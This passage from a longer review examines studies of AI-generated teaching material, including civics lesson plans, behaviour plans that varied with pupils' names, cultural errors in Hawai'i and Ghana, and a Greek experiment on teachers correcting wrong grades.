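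One activity from a ChatGPT plan on political protest illustrates both scales. The teacher splits the class into groups and assigns each a protest to study: the 1963 March on Washington, the 2017 Women's March, the 2019 Hong Kong protests or the Extinction Rebellion protests. On Bloom's scale, a group that lists dates and places is remembering, one that explains what the marchers wanted is understanding, and one that works out why one protest achieved more than another is analysing. On Banks' scale, Trust and colleagues called the activity additive. It adds several groups' protests to the course, but the plan offers no sources or guidance for looking at them from the participants' different points of view.

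### What the percentages mean

Only about 10% of the activities required higher-order thinking. The share was about a quarter in homework and optional extension tasks, compared with 7% in class work. Gemini's plans account for most of that difference, and 15 of its 57 "create" activities were the same suggestion with a different topic. A teacher who runs out of time will drop the extension tasks first, and many pupils would therefore miss the best parts of these plans.

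The researchers gave 94% of the activities no code on Banks' scale and judged nearly all the rest additive. None reached social action, and only one reached transformation, a suggestion from Gemini that pupils consider the future of civil rights activism and policy. Even that rating seems generous, since the suggestion doesn't involve anyone's experience of past events.

The 10% figure depends on some debatable choices. Lessons have to start with facts, and warm-up questions and slide presentations both count as remembering, so even a very good plan would contain a fair amount of it. The researchers also put debates and role plays under "apply", because pupils used material and argued positions that the teacher had given them. Someone who thinks a debate demands more than that would move some of these activities up, and if every "apply" activity moved up, the higher-order share would be about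 a third. The researchers settled coding disagreements by discussion and don't report how often they disagreed.

The study's other headline figure is that 6% of activities included multicultural content. If those activities were spread out evenly, as many as 46% of the plans could have contained one. Trust and Maloy instead describe this as 6% of lessons in *AI-generated lesson plans fall short on inspiring students and promoting critical thinking*, an article for general readers.

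The study also did not compare the chatbots' plans with human-written ones. Trust and colleagues cite research from 1999 in which first-year teachers often set objectives at the lowest level of thinking, and several studies that found similar weaknesses in the materials teachers sell on TPT. The chatbots' plans may be no worse than what teachers used before.

### How a plan can look complete and still be a poor guide

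Nearly all the plans followed the same order: an introduction, about four activities, a conclusion, an assessment, and often some extra tasks. The chatbots used this sequence whether the topic was the three branches of government or political protest. A supervisor who glances at a plan looks for these headings, so a plan that has them can pass regardless of its content.

Gaps are harder to notice than errors, as with the car task from the Munich trial. ChatGPT wrote a plan on civil rights and equal protection for race, gender and disability that didn't mention the Americans with Disabilities Act of 1990 or any activist for women's or disability rights. The plans on citizens' rights left out when Black Americans (1868) and Native Americans (1924) gained citizenship. They also omitted *United States v. Wong Kim Ark*, the 1898 Supreme Court case that established citizenship by birth. A teacher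 who knows this history could fill the gaps in a few minutes, but one who doesn't could miss them because an omission leaves no false statement to notice.

Some of the researchers' other complaints are less convincing. They fault a plan on the Declaration of Independence for pairing the Declaration only with Thomas Paine's *Common Sense* and leaving out writers such as Abigail Adams and Phillis Wheatley. But two eighteenth-century documents are plenty of reading for thirteen-year-olds in one lesson.

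The chatbots also had no information about the pupils. In one activity on citizens' rights, groups debated from the perspectives of citizens and noncitizens. That might go well in some classes but very badly in one where some pupils fear that their parents will be deported. A teacher would know if her pupils had this fear, but she probably wouldn't think to mention it in a prompt.

The tendency towards recall probably comes from the training data. Trust and Maloy point out that these chatbots learned largely from text across the internet and were not built specifically for teaching. The internet contains many lesson plans in which the teacher presents facts and the pupils repeat them.

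### Short prompts and 2024 models

It is partly fair to object that the researchers gave a low-effort prompt to chatbots that are now long out of date. GPT-4o is far behind current models, which would very likely write richer plans, especially if a teacher asked for them.

In 2024, asking for a "highly interactive" lesson cut the share of recall activities in Gemini's plans from 61% to 43%, but the share at the "create" level went from 9% to 8%, and Copilot's plans barely changed. Trust and Maloy recommend a much longer prompt that names the grade and asks for at least three activities at the top two levels of Bloom's taxonomy, along with "hidden histories" and social action in Banks' sense. They don't report testing it. It would probably improve results on their own measures, since it asks for the features they measure, but a teacher who can write it already knows what a good civics lesson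 needs.

*Mixed-Method Analysis of Preservice Teachers’ Evaluation of AI-Generated Social Justice Lesson Plans*, an April 2026 conference paper in which trainees rated AI plans, warns against assuming that extra prompts and details produce better plans.

Software made for teachers seems to have similar weaknesses. In *Pedagogical Biases in AI-Powered Educational Tools*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues analysed 90 plans from commercial lesson-plan generators and found that most put the teacher at the centre and gave pupils little choice. Trust, Maloy and Xu have since studied 450 civics plans, some of them from the teachers' tools MagicSchool, Brisk and Eduaide. According to UMass Amherst's *College of Education Researchers Receive Outstanding Paper Award* (2026), most of the plans had no interactive technology, and the technology they included was mostly for showing videos or slides. This finding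 is weaker evidence of a problem, because a good civics lesson may not need a screen.

A blind comparison with trainees' lesson plans is more favourable to ChatGPT. In *Bots and Beginners*, Kessner and Kaka (2025) had ten social studies teacher educators with doctorates rate six high-school lesson plans without knowing where each came from. Trainees wrote three of them during teaching practice in their final semester, and ChatGPT produced the other three for the same standards and topics. Kessner and Kaka's companion article, *Can ChatGPT Make Quality Social Studies Lesson Plans?* (2025), lists the topics as gay rights, civics and the Civil Rights Movement.

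The AI plans scored higher on nearly every measure, including clarity, the match between objectives and assessment, and even the use of inquiry, in which pupils investigate a question for themselves. Many raters said they would rather teach from the AI plans. Kessner and Kaka, who were initially sceptical of AI, concluded that it offers at least a strong starting point.

The raters were more critical of the AI plans in their comments than in their scores, often describing the inquiry as superficial or formulaic. The trainees' plans were uneven but sometimes went deeper, with primary sources and more complex questions. This resembles the result in the Philippines, where ChatGPT's plans were better organised but less creative than the trainees' own.

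All ten raters read the same six plans, so the study gives a fair idea of what experts thought of those plans but is weak evidence of how ChatGPT's plans generally compare with trainees'. The trainees may also have lost marks for clarity because they were writing for themselves and could leave out things they already knew.

Trust and colleagues compared AI plans with an ideal, while Kessner and Kaka compared them with beginners' work, so their findings are compatible. A trainee may be right that ChatGPT's plan is better than hers, and so have good reason to trust the next one, even if her pupils spend most of the lesson on recall.

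All these studies assess the output, not what teachers did with it, so they don't show how common over-reliance is. Trust and colleagues acknowledge this, and list as an open question whether teachers follow AI plans step by step or rework them. The English survey in which only 1% of teachers had planned their latest lesson entirely with AI suggests that most rework the plans or use them for parts of a lesson. But reworking may not fix these faults. Trust and colleagues cite a 2019 study which found that teachers who took materials from the internet tended to adapt them to pupils' needs and abilities rather than improve the quality or diversity of the content. If teachers treat AI plans the same way, they will simplify the wording without noticing that the Disabilities Act is missing.

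### Behaviour plans that changed with the pupil's name

Common Sense Media (2025), an American nonprofit that advises families on media and technology, examined a wider range of output in its risk assessment *AI Teacher Assistants*. It tested Gemini in Google Classroom, MagicSchool, Curipod and the teacher assistant in Khan Academy's Khanmigo. It rated such tools a "moderate risk" overall, the middle of its five levels, which combine the likelihood and seriousness of harm.

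Chalkbeat's *AI teacher tools display racial bias when generating student behavior plans* (2025) describes a test of the tools in MagicSchool and Gemini that write behaviour intervention plans, which set out how staff should respond to a pupil whose behaviour causes problems. The testers entered the same prompt about a pupil who struggled with reading and behaved aggressively. They ran it 50 times with names they expected the software to associate with white pupils and 50 times with names they expected it to associate with Black pupils. Half the names in each set were girls' and half were boys'.

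For Annie, Gemini recommended "consistent non-escalating responses" and consistent positive reinforcement. For Lakeesha, it recommended "immediate" responses to aggression and positive reinforcement for desired behaviours. For Kareem, it recommended only defining expectations clearly and teaching replacement behaviours. In *More Schools Are Considering Education-Focused AI Tools* (Coffey, 2025), Robbie Torney, who runs Common Sense Media's AI programmes, says that across many chats the white girls' names drew more supportive answers, while the Black-coded names drew shorter, less helpful ones.

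Torney also explained to Prothero (2025), in *Are AI Teacher Assistants Reliable?*, why teachers would miss this. When he read the plans for Black-coded names one at a time, he thought they were pretty good. He saw the differences only when he compared the whole set with the plans for white-coded names.

Lakeesha's teacher sees only one plan, and it is reasonable. Accepting it isn't over-reliance on AI, because she couldn't have known that Annie would get a gentler one, even by reading the plan more carefully. She could leave out the name, as MagicSchool tells its users to do, though other details in a prompt might also hint at a pupil's race. Or she could write the plan without AI, as Common Sense Media recommends, because a good behaviour plan draws on information gathered over a long time.

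It's hard to tell how big the difference was. Chatbots word their answers differently each time, so three quoted plans could differ by chance. The stronger evidence is the pattern across the hundred names, but the press accounts describe it without counts or a statistical test. Google and MagicSchool both said they couldn't replicate the pattern, though Chalkbeat doesn't report how they tried. They may have checked too few names to detect a difference that appears only across many plans, or the pattern may have been weak to begin with.

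Google nevertheless switched off the shortcut in Classroom that prompted teachers to generate behaviour strategies while it did more testing. MagicSchool, which had advertised its assistant as "an unbiased tool", told Chalkbeat that it warns users about bias and was working with Common Sense Media to detect it better.

Other failures in the assessment were easier to spot. *Research highlights areas of concern with AI teacher assistants*, a summary by the California School Boards Association (CSBA), reports that testers asked about the false claim that Haitian immigrants in Ohio were eating pets. Neither Khanmigo nor MagicSchool pointed out that it was false, and both suggested lessons linking economic conditions to Haitians' survival strategies. Prothero reports that MagicSchool produced religious images of Jesus when asked for a picture of a "thug". A teacher who reviewed this material would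 probably reject it, but CSBA notes that many of the tools made it very easy to send material to a class without reviewing it.

The assessment also warns that new teachers are more likely to rely too heavily on AI (quoted in Government Technology's *What Are the Risks of AI Assistants for Teachers?*, 2025). That is plausible, but Common Sense Media tested software, not teachers. Torney's example is a tool that rewrites texts at an easier level. A struggling reader may well need an easier text on a given day, but one who gets only easier texts all year won't progress to grade-level texts. Each simplified text would look fine to an inexperienced teacher. Unlike the problem with the names, though, she could catch this one by herself if she kept track of what she had given the pupil to read.

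## Cultural errors in AI teaching material: Hawai'i and Ghana

Good records help a teacher notice that a pupil is getting only easy texts, but she has to know Hawaiian stories to notice that ChatGPT has mixed up two of them on a worksheet. Hawai'i is a good place to study this problem because the state has required its public schools to teach Hawaiian language and culture since 1987, while many of its teachers have recently moved there from the mainland. Twenty-two public schools also have Kaiapuni programmes, in which lessons are in Hawaiian.

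Meanwhile, Hawai'i's schools are piloting the AI tool MagicSchool, according to News From The States. In Civil Beat's *Artificial intelligence is here to stay are Hawaii schools ready* (2026), Winston Sakurai of the state education department said he wants people to embrace the technology but "cannot afford to burn people out".

### What 22 educators noticed

Zhao, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Knowledge Counts*, describe four one-hour workshops that they held in March 2025 at two public elementary schools on O'ahu. Twenty-two educators attended after school hours, and each received a $40 gift card. All but one had used AI, 15 had used it for teaching, and about 40% had used it for work on Hawaiian culture, such as translating into Hawaiian. Half said they had come across bias when using it for teaching.

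Some of the output they described was wrong. One teacher asked ChatGPT to organise the year's mo'olelo, the traditional stories that the state's standards require pupils to learn. It gave her the one in which Maui catches the sun, but her class had read a different one, about Maui and finding the Hawaiian islands. AI-written Hawaiian also left out the 'okina, a consonant that looks like an apostrophe and stands for a catch in the throat, and used phrases that a native speaker wouldn't put in a letter.

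Other output was shallow or one-sided. A teacher who asked for pictures of Hawai'i kept getting people in hula skirts. Another complained that AI output presented the islands' history from the US government's point of view and left out that of Queen Lili'uokalani, Hawai'i's last monarch. When the researchers showed teachers an AI image of a modern Hawaiian classroom, they said it looked like the 1980s and that all the children seemed to be Polynesian. One teacher guessed that about 30% of the pupils at her school were white.

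A teacher who asks a chatbot to make a worksheet more Hawaiian may get stereotypes such as hula skirts, but without that request the worksheet may be about somewhere else. Printed materials have the latter problem too. The teachers said that standardised tests mention snow days and basements, which their pupils have never seen, and this is one reason they would like AI to help.

The researchers also showed the groups a maths puzzle that a chatbot had written for fifth-graders in Honolulu. In it, Malia picks 4 more pineapples than Leilani, Leilani picks twice as many as Kai, and together they pick 28. Most participants found the pineapples offensive because of the part plantations played in the colonisation of Hawai'i. They would have preferred something from their pupils' lives, such as kalo (taro).

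The puzzle also has a mathematical fault. If Kai picks *x* pineapples, Leilani picks 2*x* and Malia 2*x* + 4, so 5*x* + 4 = 28 and Kai picks 4.8 pineapples. A total of 29 would have worked, with 5, 10 and 14. The discussion that Zhao and colleagues report covers only the choice of fruit. A teacher who replaced the pineapples with kalo would have fixed the cultural problem but still given students a puzzle with no sensible answer, much like the car task in the Munich trial.

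The workshops are good evidence that these errors happen, but not of how often. The researchers opened each session with a short presentation on AI's uses and biases, which may have prompted participants' memories. They also picked the sample outputs after consulting local educators, and the participants were volunteers from two schools.

### What ChatGPT left out about Captain Cook

In one of the researchers' examples, ChatGPT answered a question about the British navigator James Cook and his relationship with Hawai'i. It wrote that Hawaiians initially welcomed Cook, that "tensions grew over time", and that his visit "ended tragically with his death" in 1779.

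The answer omits that Cook tried to kidnap Kalani'ōpu'u, the ruling chief of the island of Hawai'i. It also omits that Cook's crew brought venereal diseases and tuberculosis, which killed thousands of Native Hawaiians.

A teacher who checks the answer against an encyclopaedia will find every statement in it true. But it omits what anyone did to cause the tensions, and the only death it mentions is Cook's, described as tragic. A pupil could reasonably conclude that the Hawaiians welcomed a guest and then for some reason turned on him, and could explain Cook's death in a test only by writing that tensions had grown.

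Even a short answer has room for "Cook tried to kidnap the ruling chief", which is only three words longer than "tensions grew over time" and explains far more. Leaving out the kidnapping attempt is like leaving the Disabilities Act out of the American civics plans, but it also changes who seems to be at fault.

The researchers also showed teachers a chatbot that played Cook in conversation with a pupil and presented his exploits in Hawai'i as feats of navigation. The real Cook might well have done the same. The problem lies partly in the exercise, because a chat with only one party to a conflict will give only that party's story, even with a perfect model.

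### How a cultural error reaches a class

Xiao, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *How K-12 Teachers Adapt Generative AI to Local Classroom Demands*, argue that uneven training data gives chatbots a "default culture", usually that of the country where the developer is based. They cite a finding that over 80% of the content in Natural Questions, a widely used collection of English-language text, came from the United States. African languages are even less well represented. According to *Education-centered critical policy analysis of AI* (2026), Ghanaian-language resources remain too limited for full use in schools, partly because they don't cover the dialects, local examples and shades of meaning found in classroom talk. Stories passed on by word of mouth may be missing from the training data altogether.

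A model learns from its training text which words are likely to follow others, so it tends to answer an open question with the most common answer in that text. A prompt that names a place and its circumstances makes other answers more likely, but teachers tend to write short prompts.

Between March and May 2024, Nyaaba, Wright and Choi gave OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo and Google's Gemini 1.5 the same prompts for different places, including Ghana and the United States (*Generative AI and digital neocolonialism in global education*, 2026). They report that Gemini gave the same four seasons for both countries, although West Africa has two main seasons.

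The test is less damning than it sounds, because the prompt that Nyaaba and colleagues print, "what seasons are there in a year?", doesn't mention Ghana. If that is all they typed, Gemini treated the seasons of temperate countries as those of the whole world, which is a milder fault than getting Ghana's climate wrong. Both models are also long out of date, and a current one would very probably get the seasons right if a teacher named the country. Still, the test shows how a model fills gaps in a prompt. The same thing happened when the researchers asked for an introductory lesson on environmental science and got a plan in which pupils needed their own computers or tablets, which many public schools in poorer countries don't have.

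Like wrong dates, this error is hard to spot because the answer is fluent and gives no sign that the chatbot has assumed a location. Hawaiian text without the 'okina looks equally convincing to anyone who doesn't read Hawaiian.

Whether the error reaches the class now depends on what the teacher knows. Almost any teacher in Ghana would notice that a worksheet about autumn leaves was out of place. But when Zhao and colleagues showed one group in Hawai'i an inaccurate AI picture of an 'ohe kāpala, a carved bamboo stamp for decorating cloth, the participants said they had never heard of the object. Pupils in Hawai'i learn to make these stamps in art lessons. A Native Hawaiian participant in another group expected that new teachers from the mainland "100% would just use it without thinking twice". This is one person's guess, but the first group's reaction makes it plausible.

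The risk therefore depends on how well the teacher knows the culture in the material, and an absurd error may do less harm than a subtle one. Nyaaba and colleagues recommend adding local detail to the prompt, which is good advice for a teacher who has that detail. A newcomer who has never heard of the stamp can't ask for an accurate picture of it. Careful reading wouldn't have helped her, as with the biased behaviour plans, so it would be harsh to accuse her of over-reliance. The charge is fairer if her school had someone she could have asked and she didn't bother, because teaching Hawaiian culture is part of her job.

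Xiao and colleagues offer a way to compare such cases by how much work the teacher has to do. They interviewed 30 teachers who use AI often, ten each in South Africa, Taiwan and the United States. Letters to parents usually needed only minor edits. Test questions at the wrong level and vague passages about local cultures took repeated prompting and the teacher's own knowledge to fix. In some cases no amount of work helped, because the tool didn't support the language, nobody had digitised the knowledge, or a filter blocked the topic. A 2024 test by Nyaaba and colleagues fits this last group. When asked for another way to say "God is good" in Gurune, a language of northern Ghana, the chatbot couldn't provide one.

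The scheme is useful for deciding which tasks to give to AI, but effort is an imperfect measure of output quality because teachers spend no effort on errors they miss.

### Three tools for checking, and who should use them

Zhao and colleagues asked the Hawai'i participants to design tools for finding bad output. One group wanted to click on a source and see its author, the author's *kumu* (teacher), that teacher's own *kumu*, and so on. Mo'olelo and proverbs have several legitimate versions, so a teacher can't check them against a single correct one. She judges a version by who told it and who taught that person.

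This would be hard to build. Researchers can't yet reliably tell which training texts a chatbot's answer came from, though software might find related sources. Someone would also have to collect trustworthy material and record its lineage. Some Kaiapuni teachers said they were afraid to put their own materials online in case hostile people misused them, so the best sources may also be the most difficult to collect.

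Participants also wanted a small chart showing whose account an answer gives and whose is missing. For the Cook answer, it might show that the account leaves out what Cook did to Hawaiians and what his crew's diseases did. Software can sort statements by topic and by the side they take. But an answer could have included any number of other views, so in practice a person would have to name the one to look for, and a newcomer may not know which to name. Zhao and colleagues add that such a chart could do harm by presenting a historical wrong as one perspective among several. For instance, it could make the deaths from disease look like a Hawaiian opinion rather than a fact.

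The third tool would flag problems with a bright, obvious warning and let pupils report a suspected bias and its type. It is the easiest of the three to build, and participants liked it partly as a lesson in critical reading. Teachers can do something similar without the tool. In *Do Teachers Dream of GenAI Widening Educational (In)equality* (2025), one teacher described using AI output to make pupils aware of local differences in language.

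Each of these tools needs someone who knows the culture, which is the main reason Zhao and colleagues want a community to do the checking. Most participants objected to the pineapple puzzle, but some in one workshop saw no bias in it. If each teacher checks alone, pupils' protection depends on which teacher they have.

The researchers sketch a browser add-on that would work with ChatGPT, Gemini and other chatbots. A teacher who knows the history could report that the Cook answer leaves out the kidnapping, and her report would go into a shared database along with some information about her. A newcomer who got a similar answer the next year could check the database and find the report. If there were no report but the answer still made her uneasy, she could send it to a more experienced member of the community. The community would keep the database on its own machines so that companies couldn't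 train on it without giving the community something in return.

I'm not aware of any reason why this couldn't work, but nobody has tried it, and several things could go wrong.

The newcomer has to feel uneasy first, or make a habit of looking things up. Chatbots also word their answers differently each time, so matching a new answer to an old report may be hard. The work would fall mostly on Native Hawaiian educators, who are already busy, and Zhao and colleagues warn against overloading them. The workshops also disagreed on who should be in charge. One group favoured state education officials, another wanted no government involvement, and a third preferred to let each school decide. In an Indian project, curators review AI lesson plans instead.

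### How Ghana's planners use local material

Another option is to give the chatbot local knowledge before it writes anything. *Glocalizing Generative AI in Education for the Global South* (Nyaaba, 2025) describes a customised version of ChatGPT for trainee teachers in Ghana. Nyaaba loaded it with the country's teacher-education curriculum, lecture notes, past exam questions and the handbooks trainees use on school placements.

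It works by retrieval. When a trainee sends a request, the software searches the stored documents for relevant passages and passes them to the model along with the request. The model, which is itself unchanged, then uses these Ghanaian passages to write its answer.

The assistant also asks questions, so trainees don't have to know how to write a good prompt. It finds out which college the trainee attends, then asks for the year of study (type 1, 2, 3 or 4) and the programme (early grade, upper grade or junior high). It fetches the course material only after it has these answers.

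The Culturally Responsive Lesson Planner, which Nyaaba designed with Xiaoming Zhai, applies the same idea to lesson plans. It prompts teachers for the local language, customs and curriculum details before drafting the lesson. For an art lesson on design for 45 pupils in a district of Ghana's Upper West Region, it suggested engraved calabashes, woven baskets and the pottery of the Dagaare-speaking people there, along with leaves and sticks that pupils could collect. A teacher who asked for "a lesson on design" without such details would be much less likely to get any of these suggestions.

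Retrieval can supply facts and examples, but it doesn't teach the model a language, so a curriculum document in English won't improve its Dagbani. The trainees' assistant can answer in Twi, Dagbani, Mampruli and Dagaare, but Nyaaba reports that it sometimes made things up, particularly in under-represented languages.

### Four experts rate the planner

Nyaaba, Nabang and colleagues (2025), in *Human Experts’ Evaluation of Generative AI for Contextualizing STEAM Education*, compared the planner's lessons with official ones from Ghana's national curriculum council. They recruited four experts in teacher education, one each for computing, science, creative arts and mathematics. Each expert chose an official lesson plan, used the planner to make a matching one, scored it on 25 items in five groups, and then compared the two plans in writing.

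The official computing lesson plan is entirely in English and asks pupils to describe three principles of information security (confidentiality, integrity and availability). The planner's version explains them with familiar examples. Telling someone your mobile-money PIN breaks confidentiality, a teacher secretly changing your marks breaks integrity, and a register locked in the head teacher's drawer isn't available. Pupils discuss these examples in a mixture of Dagbani and English.

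The table gives the average score in each group of items. The bottom row is calculated from the individual scores.

| Group of items | Computing | Science | Creative arts | Mathematics | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher agency (room to adapt the plan) | 3.2 | 3.6 | 4.0 | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| Contextual relevance | 3.6 | 3.0 | 4.0 | 3.0 | 3.4 |
| Bias awareness | 3.4 | 3.0 | 3.2 | 2.6 | 3.05 |
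| Linguistic responsiveness | 3.4 | 2.8 | 3.2 | 2.8 | 3.05 |
| Cultural representation | 2.4 | 2.0 | 3.4 | 1.2 | 2.25 |
| All 25 items | 3.2 | 2.9 | 3.6 | 2.6 | 3.1 |

Nyaaba and colleagues describe a scale from 0 (not evident) to 3 (strongly evident), but many of the scores are 4. The scale probably ran from 0 to 4, so it is unclear whether a 3 meant "strongly evident" or was only the second-highest score.

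The scores are high for local relevance and low for cultural representation, which includes affirming diverse identities and portraying them accurately. This fits the idea that a planner can easily add a calabash but struggles to represent several peoples well. In mathematics, though, a low score may mean little. The lesson got 0 for challenging monocultural norms, but it was on word problems with whole numbers, which seem to leave little room for that.

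The experts' written comments mostly favoured the planner. The experts found its objectives clearer and more local, its activities more engaging and its materials cheaper to obtain. The official plans did better on national priorities such as inclusion, sustainability and digital literacy.

### What four raters can and cannot show

The experts didn't score the official plans, so the claim that the planner's lessons were better rests on written comparisons. The experts also knew which plans were AI-generated and had made those plans themselves. They typed in the local details, so some of what they admired may have been their own knowledge. A trainee with less local knowledge might get a worse lesson.

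Only one expert rated each subject, so a low score could reflect a weak plan or a strict rater. The creative arts plan may have been better than the mathematics plan, or the arts expert may have been more generous. Having two experts score all four plans would have helped more than two extra subjects.

The experts' criteria also favour the planner, because a plan made for one district will always look more local than an official plan. An official plan has to serve a whole country with dozens of languages, and its writers presumably expect teachers to add local examples. A tougher test would compare the planner's output with an official plan that a good teacher had spent half an hour adapting.

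Four experts are enough, however, to show that a particular fault exists. One wrote that "most of the translations are not accurate", and a single competent reader of the language can settle that. The comment is also a reason to be cautious about the scores, because translation and multilingual support averaged 3.75, the joint second-highest result of the 25 items. The experts may have been marking whether the plan offered translations, not whether they were right. Another pointed out that pupils who don't speak the chosen local language would be left out, which is a problem in a mixed class.

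An earlier comparison found that the planner did better than an ordinary GPT model on cultural relevance, accuracy and fit with the curriculum, but the comparison covered only one seventh-grade science lesson. Nobody has yet observed the planner's lessons being taught, so whether pupils learn more from them is unknown.

*GenAITEd Ghana* (Nyaaba, Kyeremeh and colleagues, 2026) reports an expert review of a newer system that draws its answers from approved curriculum material. The experts thought it suited Ghanaian teacher education, but warned that student teachers might rely on it too much and neglect learning that needs human judgment and contact with other people.

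### Trainees in Algeria

Most trainees have no specialised planning tool and must adapt ordinary chatbot output themselves. In January 2025, Tobbi interviewed 44 final-year trainees at a teacher-training college in Constantine for *Algerian Pre-service English Teachers' Perceptions of AI-Assisted Lesson Planning*. Half were on placement in middle schools and half in secondary schools.

Nearly all the trainees saw AI as a good starting point that needed a lot of work. It gave them a sequence for a 45-minute lesson and saved them from starting with a blank page. But several said its examples didn't suit Algerian schools. One got a sample text "full of references my students couldn't relate to" and changed every example to match the syllabus. Others had to rework activities for schools without Wi-Fi. The trainees also complained that AI plans rarely included guidance on how to grade an activity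 or what to do with pupils who struggle with basic grammar.

This is more encouraging than the Munich trial, where trainees left most of ChatGPT's tasks unchanged. One likely reason is that the Algerian trainees knew their pupils, which makes a foreign reference easier to spot than a missing number in a physics problem.

The other likely reason is that Tobbi, like the researchers who interviewed American teachers, relied on self-reports. Supervisors and inspectors judge the trainees' work, and some trainees feared a penalty for a plan that looked AI-made. One said they would make "extensive changes" to an AI plan and be ready to explain every choice to an inspector. Tobbi suggests observing lessons and analysing the plans that trainees submit.

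That fear could push trainees to think hard about each choice, or just to reword the plan until it no longer sounds like ChatGPT. Tobbi found signs of rewording, with trainees keeping raw AI output out of their formal documents. A researcher could tell the two apart by comparing the AI draft with the plan the trainee handed in to see whether the examples and the grading had changed or only the phrasing.

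## Greek teachers asked to correct wrong grades

A marked exercise is easier to study than a trainee's AI-drafted plan, because the right answers add up to a right mark. Comparing the AI draft with the plan she hands in would show what she changed, but someone would still have to judge what she ought to have changed. In an experiment with 1,339 practising teachers across Greece, Goulas and colleagues showed each teacher a pupil's work with a wrong mark on it and asked what mark it deserved.

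### One exercise and a mark of 5

The teachers volunteered after invitations through school e-mail lists, regional school boards and professional forums. They weren't paid, but €0.50 went to charity for each completed survey. Each teacher first marked a practice exercise so the researchers could measure how generously she usually marked. She then saw another exercise in her own subject (mathematics, science, Ancient Greek or Modern Greek) with 5 out of 10 already entered. About half the teachers read that a colleague had given this mark, and the others read that an algorithmic grading system had.

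The exercise had five parts worth two points each, and a list beside it showed which were right and wrong. In one version four parts were right, so the fair mark was 8 and the 5 was too harsh, while in the other only one was right, so the fair mark was 2 and the 5 was too generous. The survey software picked the label and the version at random. The mark should have looked odd in either version, because no number of right answers adds up to 5.

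Goulas and colleagues chose the mark of 5 themselves rather than having an AI grade the work. They checked that ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, made similar kinds of mistakes when grading such exercises. Because the two groups saw the same work and the same mark, any difference between them comes from the label or from chance. The label "algorithmic grading system" may sound like officially tested software, so teachers might defer less to a mark from ChatGPT, which many of them have seen make mistakes.

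### How much of the error survived

The main measure is the grading fairness gap, the absolute difference between the teacher's mark and the fair mark. If the fair mark is 8, a teacher who keeps a suggested 5 has a gap of 3, and one who raises it to 7 has a gap of 1. The suggested mark was three points off in both versions, so the average gap divided by three is roughly the share of the error that remained after teachers reviewed it.

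| | Mark of 5 too harsh (fair mark 8) | Mark of 5 too generous (fair mark 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Average gap, colleague's label | 1.384 | 1.930 |
| Average gap, AI label | 1.584 | 1.813 |
| Share of error left, colleague's label | 46% | 64% |
| Share of error left, AI label | 53% | 60% |
| Raw difference, AI minus colleague | 0.200 | −0.117 |
| Difference with controls (95% confidence interval) | 0.300 (0.104 to 0.496) | −0.108 (−0.627 to 0.412) |
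| Teachers | 677 | 662 |

If an AI tool marked pupils three points too low and their teacher reviewed the marks as these teachers did, the pupils would still end up about 1.6 points short on average, compared with about 1.4 points if a colleague had made the same mistakes. These averages could mean that about half the teachers left the wrong grade alone and the rest corrected it fully, or that nearly all of them moved it about halfway.

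Goulas and colleagues report that the gap was 22% larger under the AI label, and most news coverage repeats this figure. It comes from an estimate that adjusts for differences between the two groups in things like age, education and the mark they gave the practice exercise. That estimate is 0.300 points, or 22% of the 1.384-point gap under the colleague's label. The raw difference is 0.200 points (14%), and adjusting only for subject and county gives 0.264 points (19%). All three estimates are legitimate, since random assignment makes groups alike only on average, and adjusting for the remaining differences usually makes an estimate more precise. But 22% is the largest of the three. A fair summary is that the AI label left pupils another two or three tenths of a point short on a ten-point scale.

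Chance differences between the groups could have produced some of this effect. Across both versions, the teachers who saw the AI label had given the practice exercise 6.5 on average, while those who saw the colleague's label had given it 6.7. Stricter teachers would leave more of a harsh mark in place, and this gap is as big as the raw effect. The gap probably doesn't explain the effect, though, because the estimate grew when Goulas and colleagues controlled for the practice marks and other traits.

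### Generous marks were corrected less

When the 5 was too generous, the label made no clear difference. *AI blind spot*, a feature about the study from Monash University, where one of the researchers works, reports that teachers corrected lenient mistakes at similar rates whoever had made them. The similar rates aren't reassuring, because teachers left about 60% of the error in place under the AI label and 64% under the colleague's. On average, a pupil with one right answer out of five ended up with close to 4 out of 10.

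Teachers may simply dislike giving anyone a 2. Some may have wanted to give credit for effort or for a half-right answer. Comments at the end of the survey suggest that many Greek teachers consider more than the answers when they grade. One asked how to grade a child from Egypt who would be married off at 12 if held back a year. The pupils in the experiment had no such histories, but teachers who usually consider them may be reluctant on principle to give the lowest marks.

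The finding of no AI effect here is less certain than the finding for harsh marks. Its confidence interval is more than two and a half times as wide and includes effects as large as the one for harsh marks. The two estimates differ by about 0.41, with a standard error of about 0.28 if the two groups of teachers are independent. That is less than the roughly two standard errors usually required for significance. Goulas and colleagues report a significant difference when they analyse both versions in a single model, which may be more precise because teachers from the same counties appear in both. Still, there is stronger evidence that the AI label matters for harsh marks than that it matters only for them.

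### The answer list made the right mark easy to see

Teachers in this experiment could check a grade without knowing any mathematics or Ancient Greek, by counting the right answers on the list and multiplying by two. In the Munich trial, trainees passed on physics tasks with missing information, but many of them couldn't have spotted the fault. Because the Greek teachers were able to spot the wrong grades, the errors they left fit the definition of over-reliance much better.

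The list also makes the task unlike real marking. Teachers don't normally get a key that has already been applied to the pupil's work, and essays can't have one. Goulas and colleagues note that ambiguity, time pressure and tiredness could make teachers rely on AI more, or could make them think harder for themselves. I'd guess they would rely on it more, because people who are unsure of their own mark have more reason to accept another. But in real marking, teachers know the pupil and have to face her the next day, whereas the teachers in this study spent a median of seven minutes on the whole survey, and no real pupil's mark depended on it.

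Some teachers may also have doubted the list. A teacher who sees four right answers and a grade of 5 might think the first marker took points off for messy working, and settle on 7 as a compromise. This would be reasonable if the first marker had seen something the teacher hadn't, but the experiment included no such extra information.

A more serious weakness in the design is that every teacher saw a suggested mark. Measuring anchoring requires a group that marks the same work without seeing one. Some of the 1.38-point gap under the colleague's label is probably anchoring, but some may be politeness towards a colleague or ordinary disagreement about what the work deserved. Goulas and colleagues write that teachers anchored strongly, and cite clusters of grades at the "benchmark" as evidence. Elsewhere in the paper the benchmark is the fair mark, so those clusters may come from teachers who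 graded correctly.

Comparing the labels isolates the effect of the AI label, which is the nearest thing here to automation bias. That effect was 0.2 to 0.3 points, much smaller than the 1.38 points of error that remained when teachers thought a colleague had given the mark. Most of the remaining error therefore had nothing to do with AI, and a school that switched from AI to a human first marker would keep most of it unless the human made fewer mistakes to begin with. If anchoring is the main cause, a simple remedy would be to have teachers decide on a mark before they see the suggestion, though this would lose much of the time saved.

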